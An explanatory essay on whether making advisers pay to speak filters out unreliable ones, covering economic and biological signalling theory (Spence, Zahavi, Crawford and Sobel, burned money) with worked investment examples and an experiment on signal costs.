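# Costly advice: whether making advisers pay to speak filters out the unreliable ones

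## What costly advice is and how advisers can be unreliable

Advice is costly when the adviser must give up money, time or effort to deliver it. Most advice requires little of the adviser. Anyone can recommend a restaurant or a share, and a bad recommendation is as easy to make as a good one. Since the 1970s, economists and biologists have studied whether a listener has reason to trust a message more because its sender gave something up to send it. The answer could also matter to people who run review sites or inboxes, since they could charge others to post reviews or send messages.

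Suppose a stranger on an investors' website recommends shares in a small mining company. If messages are free, the listener learns almost nothing from receiving one. If the website charges $50 a message, the listener can infer that the stranger expected being heard to be worth more than $50 to him. He may have studied the company's accounts and want credit for being right. He may own the shares and want a buyer. Or he may be confident but have poor judgment. Any of these people might pay $50, so the listener can't tell from the fee alone which of them wrote the message.

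### Ignorance, self-interest and carelessness

A reliable adviser is one whose advice is likely to be correct. That takes knowledge, care and no wish to mislead, and an adviser may lack only one of these. The confident fool lacks knowledge. The shareholder may know a great deal but doesn't want to help. Another adviser might want to help and be able to find out what the shares are worth, but not take the trouble.

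In *Epistemic Vigilance*, a survey of how people guard against misinformation, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) distinguish accidental misinformation from deliberate deception and consider deception the greater danger. They argue that other people are mistaken no more often than we are and know things we don't, but that their interests rarely match ours exactly. This is plausible for people in general, but less reassuring about people who volunteer opinions on mining shares, because they may not be representative.

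Ignorance and carelessness are both accidental, but they respond to different incentives. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015), a paper in game theory, begins with an investment banker advising a chief executive on the purchase of a firm. The banker has little idea of the firm's value until her team researches it, and research costs money. If her reward does not depend on how the purchase turns out, the $50 charge for speaking gives her no reason to do the research, because she pays it either way. *The Economics of Advice* (2011), a model of retail financial advice, covers both the incentive to gather information and the incentive to report it truthfully.

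Star ratings show that carelessness and wrong motives are separate reasons for unreliable advice. Ofer Tchernichovski, a zoologist at Hunter College who studies rating systems, describes passengers who give a driver five stars out of laziness, and others who do it because anything less might get the driver fired. The second group know exactly how the ride went but mislead the next passenger for the driver's sake, so even an unselfish adviser can have the wrong motive. Tchernichovski proposes making raters spend some money, time or energy on feedback, so that neither cheating nor lazy rating is worthwhile. The same requirement would then have to deter both, and a delay of a few seconds may well stop a lazy click but will hardly stop someone whom a competitor pays by the review.

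A cost, then, may act on one source of unreliability and leave the others untouched. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people would recommend the mining shares if it were free: 40 reliable advisers, 20 ignorant ones, 20 who want to sell their own holdings and 20 who are careless. A $50 fee drives off all the careless, who were never very interested. The ignorant stay because they feel as sure as the reliable do, and the sellers stay because they hope to make thousands. If five reliable advisers also leave, 35 of the remaining 75 are reliable, so their share rises from 40 to 47 per cent. The fee has worked as a filter, meaning a cost that raises the share of reliable advisers among those who speak. But if 20 reliable advisers leave, the share falls to 20 in 60, or 33 per cent, even though the fee has removed every careless adviser.

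There is some experimental evidence that a cost can filter people by motive. *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action* reports a game in which players chose how much to contribute to a common fund. Groups that required a costly signal mostly deterred players with selfish strategies, although the study could not reliably estimate how much more a high cost deterred them than a low one. Players had to decide what to contribute, not give correct answers. A filter of this kind might work against a shareholder who wants a buyer but not against an incompetent adviser.

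### What the cost consists of, what it depends on and who bears it

Costly advice usually requires money, time or effort from the adviser, and each burdens some people more than others. A rich adviser barely notices a $50 fee, while an hour of filling in forms bothers someone with a job more than it bothers a crank.

The form of a cost matters less than what it depends on. A flat cost, like the website's $50, is the same for every message and every adviser. A differential cost varies with the message or the kind of adviser. For example, a rating page might make users wait longer to enter one star than three, or require a written analysis that takes an expert an hour and a novice a week.

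A lying cost is a differential cost that rises with the distance between what the adviser says and what he believes. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, writes it as *kC*(*t*′, *t*), where *t* is the truth as the adviser knows it, *t*′ is what he claims, and *k* sets how large the cost is for him. If *C* is the square of the gap between *t*′ and *t*, one of Kartik's examples, then doubling an exaggeration quadruples its cost. Kartik gives several reasons why *k* might be above zero: somebody may check the claim later and punish a false one, as tax auditors do; falsifying the evidence may take work; and experiments suggest that many people dislike lying even when nothing else deters them. His investment example is an analyst whose brokerage firm has an underwriting relationship with a company, and who tends to recommend its stock too warmly. The more the analyst's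 pay depends on accuracy, the higher his *k*. A lying cost does not deter honest mistakes, such as those of the fool who believes in his mining shares.

Economists also write about burned money, a visible expense that benefits nobody directly and serves only as a signal. The adviser chooses how much to burn, but Kartik points out that a given amount costs every type of adviser the same, which distinguishes burned money from costly lying. Burning money has no effect unless the listener sees it, whereas a compulsory fee can deter some advisers even if the listener has never heard of it.

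Advice is costly, in the sense meant here, when giving it burdens the adviser. Payments by the listener or a third party don't make it costly in this sense. When a client pays a consultant, the fee sorts listeners by how much they want the advice, and it gives advisers, including bad ones, a reason to come forward. When a fund company pays an adviser a commission for each sale, it may well create the conflict of interest that the listener is worried about. Effort, however, can fall on both adviser and listener. Sperber and colleagues observe that the communicator must work to get a message across and the audience must work to attend to it and interpret it. For example, requiring a forty-page report with every recommendation would burden both the adviser who writes it and the listener who reads it.

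### Types, signals and equilibria

In game theory, an adviser's type is whatever he knows, about himself or the world, that the listener cannot see, such as whether he has read the mining company's accounts. A signal is an action he can choose and the listener can observe and draw conclusions from, such as paying the $50. Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send and that the listener cannot verify, such as "these shares will double" in a free post.

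An equilibrium is a stable outcome in which nobody would gain by acting differently, given what everyone else does, and the listener's beliefs about advisers match how they behave. In a separating equilibrium, different types of adviser behave differently, so the listener can infer an adviser's type from their behaviour. If everyone who has read the accounts pays to write and everyone who hasn't stays silent, a message shows that its sender has read them. In a pooling equilibrium, all types behave alike. If readers and non-readers all pay, the listener learns nothing from the payment about who has read the accounts. Many outcomes fall between these two, with some unreliable advisers paying and others staying silent.

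### Where the idea came from

The economic theory starts with Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot observe an applicant's ability before hiring him, but she can observe features he cannot change, which Spence calls indices, and things he has chosen to acquire, such as education, which Spence calls signals. In his worked example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Education does not change these values, but an amount *y* of it costs less able workers *y* and able workers *y*/2, counting time and psychological strain as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who reaches the threshold nets 2 − *y*\*, so he prefers to skip education and take 1 if *y*\* is above 1. An able worker who reaches it nets 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. Any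 threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, and the employer's experience keeps confirming her belief that educated workers are worth more.

If the two groups are equally large, this sorting leaves both worse off. Without a signal, an employer would pay everybody the average, 1.5. With the signal, the less able get 1, and the able keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education, at every threshold that separates the groups. Sobel (2013), in *Giving and Receiving Advice*, mentions such nonproductive education when he explains how differences in information lead to inefficiency. A reliable adviser who faces a fee is in the same position as the able worker, because only reliable advisers pay the fee if the filter works perfectly.

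Spence's result also assumes that the signal costs less for more productive applicants, since otherwise it could not distinguish them from the rest. He adds in a footnote that the cost may fall with one kind of ability and not with another, so the same credential can be informative for one employer but not for another. This matters for advice because ignorance, self-interest and carelessness are different faults. A test that well-informed advisers find easy may be just as easy for a well-informed cheat. Like the stranger on the website, the people Spence had in mind enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, and for them signalling costs take its place.

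Two years later, Zahavi (1975) made a similar argument about birds. *Mate Selection* proposed that the peacock's tail attracts females because it is a handicap. The tail makes him more conspicuous to predators and less able to escape them, so a male who has survived with a large one has passed a test that a weaker male would fail. Zahavi concedes that a female would do better with an equally good male without such a tail, if she could identify him. Without a handicap to judge by, she has to observe males for longer, which is how Zahavi explains why warblers take longer to pair in species where the male is as drab as the female. The handicap replaces long acquaintance, much as education does reputation in Spence's market.

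*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) began the research on advice that costs nothing to give, known as cheap talk. It showed that an adviser with interests of his own may still convey some information, but only roughly, by indicating the range in which the truth lies. A message therefore does not always need a cost to be informative, and anyone who proposes one has to show that it improves on free advice.

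Zahavi's handicap principle has long been in the textbooks, but it has recently been heavily criticised. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2026) argues that biologists should reject it outright. It interprets the mathematical models as showing that signals are honest because cheating is costly, regardless of what honest signallers pay, which may be nothing. It also finds no unambiguous support for the principle in decades of field research, including work on the peacock's train. This criticism has little effect on Spence's condition, which already concerned the difference in cost between types. But it does rule out the common shortcut of trusting advisers in proportion to how much they spent. A listener would do better to ask how much a dishonest or ignorant adviser would have had to spend to send the same message, and how much that adviser could have hoped to gain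 by it.

### Two expectations about charging for advice

One expectation is that charging advisers to speak improves advice because the weak advisers leave. People with little to say, or little confidence in it, would not pay to speak, and those who remain would have better reasons for speaking.

Making advice costly could also make it worse, because people with useful information may stop giving it too. According to Princeton University (2019), classic economic theory holds that the cheapest feedback should give the best results, and the sociologist Dalton Conley, Tchernichovski and others were surprised when their research on ratings suggested the opposite. The worry behind the classic view is reasonable, because a person who shares what he knows bears the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. *Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas*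 describes how group members often free ride when contributions are costly, using the information that more motivated people supply and adding none of their own. A free rider may know exactly what the others need to hear but have more important things to do, so he need not be selfish or ill-informed.

A single fee can have both effects. In the milder version of the mining shares example, the fee raised the proportion of reliable advisers from 40 to 47 per cent but lost five good recommendations. A listener who will act on a single message should welcome that trade-off. A listener who averages hundreds of ratings gains less from it, because careless errors tend to cancel out in a large average if they lean in no particular direction, and she may have had a use for the five lost recommendations. Averaging will not remove the sellers' errors, because they all lean the same way.

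## When a fee keeps unreliable advisers silent

A fee silences an adviser when it is larger than what he expects to gain by speaking. Suppose a listener follows any advice whose author has paid to give it. A reliable adviser then gains *B*, an unreliable one gains *b*, and each pays the same flat fee, *c*. An adviser who stays silent gains nothing and pays nothing. The reliable adviser nets *B* − *c*, and he speaks unless that is negative. The unreliable adviser nets *b* − *c*, and he stays silent if that is negative. The fee therefore separates the two when

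*b* < *c* ≤ *B*.

If the fee is below this range, both kinds of adviser speak, and if it is above, neither does. When *b* is as large as *B*, no flat fee can keep out unreliable advisers without also keeping out reliable ones.

*B* and *b* measure what advisers gain from speaking, which may have little to do with what the advice is worth to the listener. A retired accountant who warns a stranger not to buy the mining shares may save her $10,000 and receive only a thank-you note, so his *B* is tiny and a $50 fee would silence him.

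Biologists know this condition from the Sir Philip Sidney game, John Maynard Smith's model of begging. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes the game. Food is worth *a* to a needy child and a smaller amount, *b*, to a healthy one, and crying lowers either child's payoff by *c*. The parent loses *d* by giving up the food, and the child, as a relative, counts a fraction *k* of that loss as its own. Only needy children cry if *b* ≤ *c* + *kd* ≤ *a*. With *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.5, *d* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.5, *c* must be between 0.35 and 0.65. If the child ignored the parent's loss (*k* = 0), the range would be 0.5 to 0.8. Similarly, a smaller fee is probably enough to silence an unreliable adviser who has some goodwill towards the listener.

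### Equal gains and unequal costs

Education separates workers by ability in a different way in Spence's model, because a given level of education earns them all the same wage but costs the more able less. Spence called this difference in cost a critical assumption, but a signal can separate people without it if some gain more from sending it than others.

In both cases, only the reliable speak when *r* ≤ *B* and *u* > *b*, where *r* and *u* are what speaking costs a reliable and an unreliable adviser. A flat fee makes *r* and *u* equal, so the reliable adviser must gain more from speaking than the unreliable one. In Spence's market the gains are equal, so speaking must cost the unreliable adviser more. Suppose a website replaces its fee with a required written analysis, which costs an expert 2 and a novice 4. If each would gain 3 from having a follower, only the expert will write the analysis.

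The two differences can also have opposite effects. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues give the example of a hungry nestling. It is weaker than a well-fed one, so begging exhausts it more, but it begs anyway because food is worth so much more to it. A fee can therefore still select reliable advisers even if it burdens them more, provided they also gain enough more from speaking.

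### What the listener gains from a perfect filter

Suppose an investor must decide whether to buy. On her own, she is right 60 per cent of the time. Half of the advisers who might write to her are right 90 per cent of the time, and the other half are right 50 per cent of the time. One adviser is available for each decision, and the investor can't tell which type.

If advice is free, every adviser gives it, and it is right 70 per cent of the time. She follows it because her own judgment is right less often. Suppose instead that advisers must pay a fee of 2 to speak, and that when she follows their advice, reliable advisers gain 4 and unreliable ones gain 1. Reliable advisers still speak because they net 2, while unreliable ones stay silent because speaking would lose them 1. Advice is now right 90 per cent of the time, but she receives half as much of it.

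She makes the other half of her decisions without advice and gets 60 per cent of them right. Overall she is right 75 per cent of the time, so the fee has improved her decisions by five percentage points, far less than the rise in the accuracy of the advice from 70 to 90 per cent suggests. She was already getting the good advice, so the fee helps only by replacing the coin-tossers' advice with her own judgment, which raises her accuracy by ten points on half of her decisions.

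A perfect filter can therefore make a listener worse off. Suppose the weaker advisers are right 65 per cent of the time instead of 50. They are still much less reliable than the others, but more reliable than the listener herself. She would be right 77.5 per cent of the time with free advice and 75 per cent with the fee. Silencing an adviser helps her only if she would be right more often without him.

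Any fee above 1 and up to 4 gives the same result, so she has no reason to prefer a higher fee within that range. Only the reliable advisers pay the fee, so they prefer a lower one.

Gains of 4 and 1 might come from reputation. If an adviser's reputation rises by 4.75 when a recommendation turns out well and falls by 2.75 when it turns out badly, someone who is right 90 per cent of the time expects to gain 4 and someone who is right half the time expects to gain 1. But an ignorant adviser who wrongly believes he is right 90 per cent of the time also expects to gain 4 and pays the fee, so a fee can remove only those ignorant advisers who know they are ignorant.

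Gains also vary among advisers of the same kind, so in practice the two groups overlap and no fee separates them completely. A fee still raises the share of reliable advisers among those who speak if reliable advisers are more likely to pay it than unreliable ones. In the mining shares example, 67 per cent of the unreliable advisers paid, so the fee raised that share when 88 per cent of the reliable ones paid and lowered it when only 50 per cent did.

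### When only the wrong advisers would pay

Now suppose a fund company pays the unreliable advisers a commission, so they gain 6 whenever the investor follows them. Reliable advisers still gain 4. If the fee is 5, a reliable adviser would lose 1 by speaking and an unreliable one would make 1, so only the unreliable advisers would pay the fee.

The investor may trust paid advice at first, but she is right only half the time when she follows it, and she eventually notices that she did better alone. Once she ignores paid advice, the unreliable advisers gain nothing by paying the fee of 5, so they stop speaking too. Without any advice, she is right 60 per cent of the time. Free advice from the same people would have raised that to 70 per cent.

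Changing the fee doesn't help. At 4 or less, both kinds of adviser pay, so the mix is the same as with no fee. Between 4 and 6, only the unreliable ones pay, and above 6 nobody does. A flat fee selects the advisers who gain most from being followed, and these will often include people who mean to profit at the listener's expense. As the fee rose, the retired accountant would stop giving advice long before the man who wants to sell his shares.

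A cost could still keep unreliable advisers silent if it were higher for them than for reliable ones. If each recommendation required an analysis that cost a reliable adviser 3 and an unreliable one 7, the reliable adviser would net 1 and the unreliable one would lose 1, despite the commission. But advisers on commission may be just as competent at analysis, in which case it would cost them 3 as well and they would still make the recommendation.

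### Why silence can survive a well-chosen fee

A fee in the right range may fail because nobody expects it to work. Suppose again that the gains are 4 and 1 and the fee is 2, and that the investor believes anyone who pays to give advice is unreliable. She ignores paid advice, so nobody pays, and she never sees evidence against her belief. This outcome, in which every adviser stays silent, is a pooling equilibrium.

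In 1987 the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion, which rules out some beliefs of this sort. It concerns actions that nobody takes in the equilibrium, such as paying the fee. The test is whether each type of adviser could gain by taking the action if the listener reacted as favourably as she reasonably could. Here an unreliable adviser who paid would lose 1 even if the investor followed him, while a reliable one would make 2. The investor should therefore conclude that anyone who pays is reliable, and follow him. A reliable adviser who foresees this will pay rather than stay silent.

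When unreliable advisers earn commissions and the fee is 5, the same reasoning keeps everyone silent. A reliable adviser would lose 1 even if the listener followed his advice, while an unreliable one could make 1, so she should assume that anyone who pays is unreliable. The criterion also doesn't overturn free advice that she already follows, because an adviser she follows gains nothing by paying 2 for a badge unless seeing it would make her act on his advice more heavily.

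Spence's workers do gain from standing out, because the pooled wage is below what an able worker is worth. With equal numbers of workers worth 1 and 2, everyone earns 1.5 if nobody studies. Suppose a worker acquires 0.75 units of education and the employer responds by paying him 2. An able worker would net 1.625 after an education cost of 0.375, which is more than 1.5, while a less able worker would net only 1.25 after a cost of 0.75. Only an able worker could gain, so the employer should infer that he is able, and the pooled wage can't be sustained. Spence noted that raising the threshold hurts able workers without affecting the less able. By the same reasoning, the criterion rules out every separating threshold except the lowest, 1, at which a less able worker is indifferent between studying and not studying.

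An outcome can survive the intuitive criterion and still leave everyone worse off than pooling would. If 90 per cent of workers are able, the pooled wage is 1.9. An able worker can still break the pool with a small amount of education, say 0.15. But once all able workers have to reach the threshold of 1, they net 1.5 and the less able get 1, both below the pooled wage.

The criterion also assumes that the listener knows what each kind of adviser stands to gain, and that she expects the advisers to know that she knows. If a commission has raised unreliable advisers' gain to 6 but she believes it is 1, she will conclude that only reliable advisers would pay a fee of 3, and she will treat advice that is right 70 per cent of the time as if it were right 90 per cent of the time.

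People and animals that learn by trial and error may never reach the point where this reasoning applies. Kane and Zollman simulated populations of parents and children in which strategies that did better than average became more common. They drew 1,000 random versions of the Sir Philip Sidney game in which fully honest begging was possible, and started each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. In nearly half of the versions, honest begging had almost no chance of becoming established. Lower begging costs improved its chances, but a pooling equilibrium remained possible in every version.

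When the penalty for crying is too small to keep every healthy child quiet, some healthy children cry and the parent sometimes refuses. This partly honest outcome, called a hybrid equilibrium, was considerably more likely to evolve than full honesty. When Kane and Zollman gave children both a cry with a large penalty and one with a small penalty, they concluded that populations would settle on partly honest use of the small-penalty cry far more often than on full honesty or on no communication.

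The advice example can also produce a hybrid equilibrium if the investor is a better judge. Suppose she is right 75 per cent of the time on her own, so that free advice, which is right 70 per cent of the time, is not worth following. Suppose also that the fee is 0.5, below the unreliable advisers' gain of 1. All the reliable advisers pay, and so do three-fifths of the unreliable ones. Paid advice is then right 75 per cent of the time, the same as her own judgement, so she is indifferent between following it and ignoring it. She follows it half the time, which is the rate at which an unreliable adviser breaks even. The fee does filter advisers, raising the reliable share of those who speak from 50 to 62.5 per cent, but it doesn't help the investor, who is still right only 75 per cent of the time, as she was without any advice.

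### Whether honest signals have to be expensive

In each case where a flat fee worked, the reliable advisers paid it. Zahavi thought something similar was true of communication in general. *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history of the idea by Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó (2020), records that he applied it to human language, art and even signals between the cells of one body. In 1990 the biologist Alan Grafen seemed to confirm it with a mathematical model in which honest signallers always bear a cost.

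Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, replied with a simple counterexample. Suppose an animal can advertise any quality up to its own at no cost, but dies if it advertises more. Every animal will then advertise its true quality. The cost of exaggerating keeps them honest, even though none of them incurs it.

The penalty doesn't have to be as extreme as death. Lachmann and colleagues proved that a smooth cost curve can have the same effect if it rises steeply enough for signals just above the honest level. They reworked Grafen's model so that honest signals cost less than 0.01 in the model's units, and a well-known model of begging chicks so that honest signals cost less than 0.001. Honesty was costly in the original models because they restricted the shape of the cost curve. Grafen assumed a particular formula, and the begging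 model assumed that a given cry costs every chick the same, however hungry it is.

That second restriction is a flat fee. Because everyone pays the same fee, reliable advisers must also pay a price high enough to deter unreliable ones, which in the worked example is above 1. A penalty for wrong advice would deter unreliable advisers while costing reliable ones less. If each wrong recommendation cost an adviser slightly more than 2, unreliable advisers, who are wrong half the time, would expect to lose slightly more than 1 per recommendation and would stay silent. Reliable advisers would lose about 0.2 on average. A refundable deposit works similarly.

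Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, took the argument further and worked out every smooth cost curve that keeps signals honest. Let *z* be the amount of some resource that a signaller asks for, *V*(*z*) its value to him, and *ẑ* the amount the receiver would want to give if she knew his quality, *q*. When costs and benefits simply add up, the adjustment to his payoff that keeps him honest has the form

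*T*(*q*, *z*) = *D*(*q*) − *V*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*V*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

The second term cancels what he would gain by asking for slightly more than *ẑ*. The third, with *ε* above zero, leaves him worse off if he asks for more or less than *ẑ*. If he is honest, *z* equals *ẑ*, so both terms vanish and only *D*(*q*) remains. *D*(*q*) is the same whatever he asks for, so it can be any number without giving him a reason to ask for more. Honest signallers may therefore pay a lot, pay nothing or even receive a bonus.

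Someone or something still has to penalise cheating. Lachmann and colleagues compare peacocks with sparrows. A sparrow's dark bib advertises fighting ability and costs almost nothing to grow, but other birds can test it by starting a fight, and they attack weak birds that have a strong bird's bib. A peahen can't check a peacock's genes before she mates with him, so the tail itself has to be costly. People can often punish liars as sparrows do. If a dealer says that a car does 30 miles to the gallon and it does 20, the buyer may sue him, hit him or ruin his reputation. She is unlikely to mind if he says it does 10, and a dealer who tells the truth faces no penalty.

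Social punishment also harms the honest when punishers make mistakes. If sparrows often misread each other's bibs, honest birds get into fights. Likewise, an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time will sometimes face an angry listener without ever having lied. Lachmann and colleagues expect people to resort to costly signals when they deal with each other only once, when nobody can check the claim, or when the gain from deception exceeds the likely punishment. All three conditions could apply to the stranger with the mining shares.

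### The best case for handicaps

Defenders of Zahavi's idea can keep much of it without claiming that it applies to every costly honest signal. Chisausky and colleagues reject the handicap principle, which holds that all costly honest signals are handicaps, but accept the handicap hypothesis, which holds that some are. In their account, costly and low-cost signals are two ends of one scale, and the shape of the cost curve determines where a signal falls on it. Honest signals cost little if the cost rises abruptly at the point where a signal becomes dishonest, but if it rises gradually, honest and dishonest signallers both bear a cost.

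Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, explain when to expect the gentle rise. Many signals began as traits that varied with quality before other animals paid attention to them. A fitter bird, for example, might fly best with a slightly longer tail. If the best length rises steeply with quality, a poor bird with a good bird's tail flies very badly, so good birds need hardly any extra length to stand out. If it rises only slightly, poor birds can copy good ones and still fly almost as well, so good birds have to grow much longer tails to stand out. With the model's other parameters set to 1, the extra length approaches 1/*β* for birds of high quality, where *β* is the slope of best length against quality. That is half a unit for a slope of 2 and two units for a slope of 0.5.

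The same could happen with written advice. Suppose a careful analyst naturally writes ten pages and a careless one writes two. To pass for careful, the careless analyst has to produce eight more pages without the material to fill them, so the careful one can stop at ten or a little over. But if the careless one naturally writes nine, he can easily add another page, and the careful analyst may have to write thirty to be sure of outdoing him. This is the strongest argument for expecting honest advisers to have to put in much more work to distinguish themselves. It applies whenever the only available signal is easy to fake.

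There is also some experimental support. In *Why not lie?*, Polnaszek and Stephens had pairs of blue jays play a signalling game and found that costs enforced honesty. Critics of the handicap principle could accept this result, because the threat of a cost can deter cheats whatever the cost to honest birds. Field evidence is no easier to interpret. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* found no harm from begging at rates above those in most earlier studies, which seems to count against handicaps. But it also notes that the costs might appear only when chicks beg dishonestly, and that well-fed chicks don't beg voluntarily. If such costs do deter dishonest begging, there will be few dishonest chicks in which to measure them.

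The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Grafen, whose 1990 model did much to support the handicap principle, co-wrote the 2018 paper, which concludes that cheap and costly signals alike are honest because faking them costs too much. Számadó and colleagues, who urged biologists in 2026 to abandon the principle, make a similar point, that the costs honest signallers bear are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. The investor's example supports both parts of that claim, because a penalty for errors worked while costing reliable advisers almost nothing, and a fee of 3 achieved nothing when unreliable advisers had a commission. The two sides still dispute how often honest signallers bear heavy costs in nature, and whether "handicap" is a useful word for it.

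### An experiment that varied the two costs separately

To find out which cost matters, an experimenter has to vary what honest signallers pay independently of what cheats would lose by switching signals. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, did this with 196 students in Budapest. The computer reassigned roles each round, making half of the students signallers and half receivers, and it made half of the signallers high-quality and half low-quality. A signaller chose one of two meaningless symbols, each with a displayed price, and the receiver who saw it decided whether to hand over a resource. Any signaller who got the resource earned 1,200 forints. A receiver earned 1,200 for giving it to a high-quality signaller or refusing a low-quality one. Each treatment lasted 20 rounds, and each group of students played three of the nine treatments.

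One symbol was the "high-intensity" signal, which honest high-quality players would be expected to use. The experimenters set its price for those players at 100, zero or minus 100 (a bonus). Separately, they varied how much more it cost than the other symbol. In one condition the two symbols cost the same. In another, the high-intensity signal cost everybody 1,500 more, so neither type should have used it to win a prize of 1,200. The condition-dependent version followed Spence's route, with equal gains and unequal costs, and the signal cost low-quality players 1,500 more but high-quality players only 200 more. A low-quality player who cheated and won would then be 300 worse off than if he had used the other symbol and lost, while a high-quality player who won with the signal would be 1,000 better off.

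The table shows how often signals matched the signaller's quality, how often receivers acted on the signal, and how often they made the right decision. Guessing would give about 50 per cent in each column.

| Condition | Honest signals | Receiver acted on signal | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest signal earns 100 | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| Honest signal is free | 57% | 55% | 53% |
| Honest signal costs 100 | 60% | 57% | 52% |
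| Both symbols cost the same | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| High-intensity signal costs everyone 1,500 more | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| It costs low-quality players 1,500 more, high-quality players 200 more | 71% | 66% | 58% |

The price honest players paid had no statistically significant effect on any of the three measures. The extra cost of cheating clearly affected all three, and receivers did better than chance only in the condition-dependent version. Honesty was highest when that version included a bonus for the honest signal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that honesty depends on waste.

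Even so, separation was far from complete, mainly because many high-quality players did not use the high-intensity signal. By the last rounds of the condition-dependent games, only about 65 per cent of them were using it, while more than 90 per cent of low-quality players were avoiding it. Receivers handed over the resource after 80 per cent of high-intensity signals and 36 per cent of the others. High-quality players who avoided the high-intensity signal therefore saved 200 forints but gave up a 44-percentage-point better chance of getting the resource, worth about 530 forints.

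Számadó and colleagues suggest that 20 rounds may have been too few to learn the game, especially when a bonus made the best strategy look odd. Rotating roles may also have mattered, because everyone spent some rounds as a receiver and stood to gain if signals were meaningful. Players did try to give the signals meaning even when the prices were no help. When both symbols cost the same, groups developed their own conventions about which one stood for high quality, though receivers still did no better than chance. When the high-intensity signal cost everyone 1,500 more, high-quality players were more likely than low-quality ones to send it, even though doing so guaranteed a loss.

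A defender of handicaps could object that honesty was never free. In all three condition-dependent treatments, high-quality players gave up 200 forints by choosing the high-intensity signal. Even when that signal came with a bonus, the other came with a larger one. The experiment shows that the price of the honest signal can be zero or negative, but not that players stay honest when the honest signal is also the cheaper choice. It also gave both types the same prize, so high-quality players never had more to gain than low-quality ones, and a flat fee can separate the two types only when they do.

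## Costly messages when adviser and listener want different things

An adviser can know exactly what the listener should do and still have a reason to slant his answer. A broker who earns commission may believe that a client should put $3,000 into mining shares but prefer that she put in $4,000, even though he has no wish to ruin her. Charging him a fee that affects only whether he speaks won't help her much, because he has something useful to tell her and she needs to work out how much of it to believe.

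### What free advice can convey

Sobel and Crawford built the standard model of this situation. Suppose the best amount for a client to invest, *t*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 thousand dollars. The adviser knows *t*, but the client does not. He sends her a message, and she invests an amount *a*. She loses (*a* − *t*)² and he loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so he always wants her to invest *b* more than is best for her. She knows *b*, which economists call his bias.

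When the adviser's bias is 1, exact reports can't work. If the listener believed them, he would report 4 when the truth was 3. If she subtracted 1 from every report, he would add 2. However she translates his numbers, he will pick the one she translates as *t* + 1 when the truth is *t*.

Vague reports can work. Suppose he says only "low" when *t* is below 3 and "high" when it is above. She then invests the average of the range, 1.5 or 6.5. When *t* is exactly 3 he wants her to invest 4, and both amounts miss that by 2.5, so he doesn't mind which he says. He prefers to say "low" when *t* is below 3 and "high" when it is above. He would still like to exaggerate a little, but saying "high" when *t* is below 3 would make her invest more than he wants.

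The same reasoning fixes every cut-off. The amount he wants at the cut-off has to lie halfway between the two investments he could bring about. If one range runs from *x*₀ to *x*₁ and the next from *x*₁ to *x*₂, then

*x*₁ + *b* = ½[(*x*₀ + *x*₁)/2 + (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2],

which rearranges to

(*x*₂ − *x*₁) − (*x*₁ − *x*₀) = 4*b*.

Each range is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it, and advice gets vaguer towards the top of the scale. A bias of 0.5 allows three ranges, with cut-offs at about 1.33 and 4.67. A bias of 2 allows two, with the cut-off at 1. At a bias of 2.5 or more, no cut-off is possible, and she invests 5 whatever he says. That can also happen at any smaller bias, since an adviser who is ignored has no reason to make his messages informative. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements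 in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem and gave a correct proof.

On average the client invests the right amount, so she is not systematically fooled. With a bias of 1, her average squared error is 3.08, compared with 8.33 if she learned nothing. The adviser's average loss is 4.08, which is her error plus *b*². If he could commit to telling the exact truth, he would lose only 1, so his wish to exaggerate adds 3.08 to his loss and gains him nothing. He therefore has a motive to look for a way of being believed, even if he has to pay for it.

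### Burning money to be believed

In *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Austen-Smith and Banks (2000) let the adviser destroy money in public as well as talk. Suppose the client expects him to burn 2*bt*, where *b* is his bias and *t* is the truth. With a bias of 1, he burns 6 when the truth is 3 and 16 when it is 8. The client then invests half the amount he burned.

When the truth is 3, he would like her to invest 4. If he burns enough to pass for 3.1, his loss from her choice falls from 1 to 0.81, a saving of 0.19, but the extra burning costs 0.2. If he burns only enough to pass for 2.9, he saves 0.2 on burning and loses 0.21 from her smaller investment. Neither change pays, and bigger ones are worse. In general, if he burns enough to pass for *s*, his total loss is

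(*s* − *t* − *b*)² + 2*bs* = (*s* − *t*)² + *b*² + 2*bt*,

which is smallest when *s* equals *t*. She learns the truth exactly.

As with a flat fee, this works only because the adviser's gains vary with the state. An investment of 8 is close to what he wants if the truth is 8, but if the truth is 3, he wants 4 and would not want an investment of 8 even if it cost him nothing.

He can also use words in most states and save burning for the highest. With a bias of 1, he might say "low" below 1 and "middle" between 1 and 6, burning nothing, and reveal the exact figure above 6 by burning. When the truth is 6, saying "middle" gets him an investment of 3.5, which is 3.5 short of what he wants and gives him a loss of 12.25. Revealing the 6 gives him a loss of 1, so he is indifferent between the two if revealing it also requires burning 11.25. Above 6, the amount burned rises by 2 for each thousand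 dollars and reaches 19.25 at the top. Her average squared error falls to 1.05, about a third of what it was with free advice.
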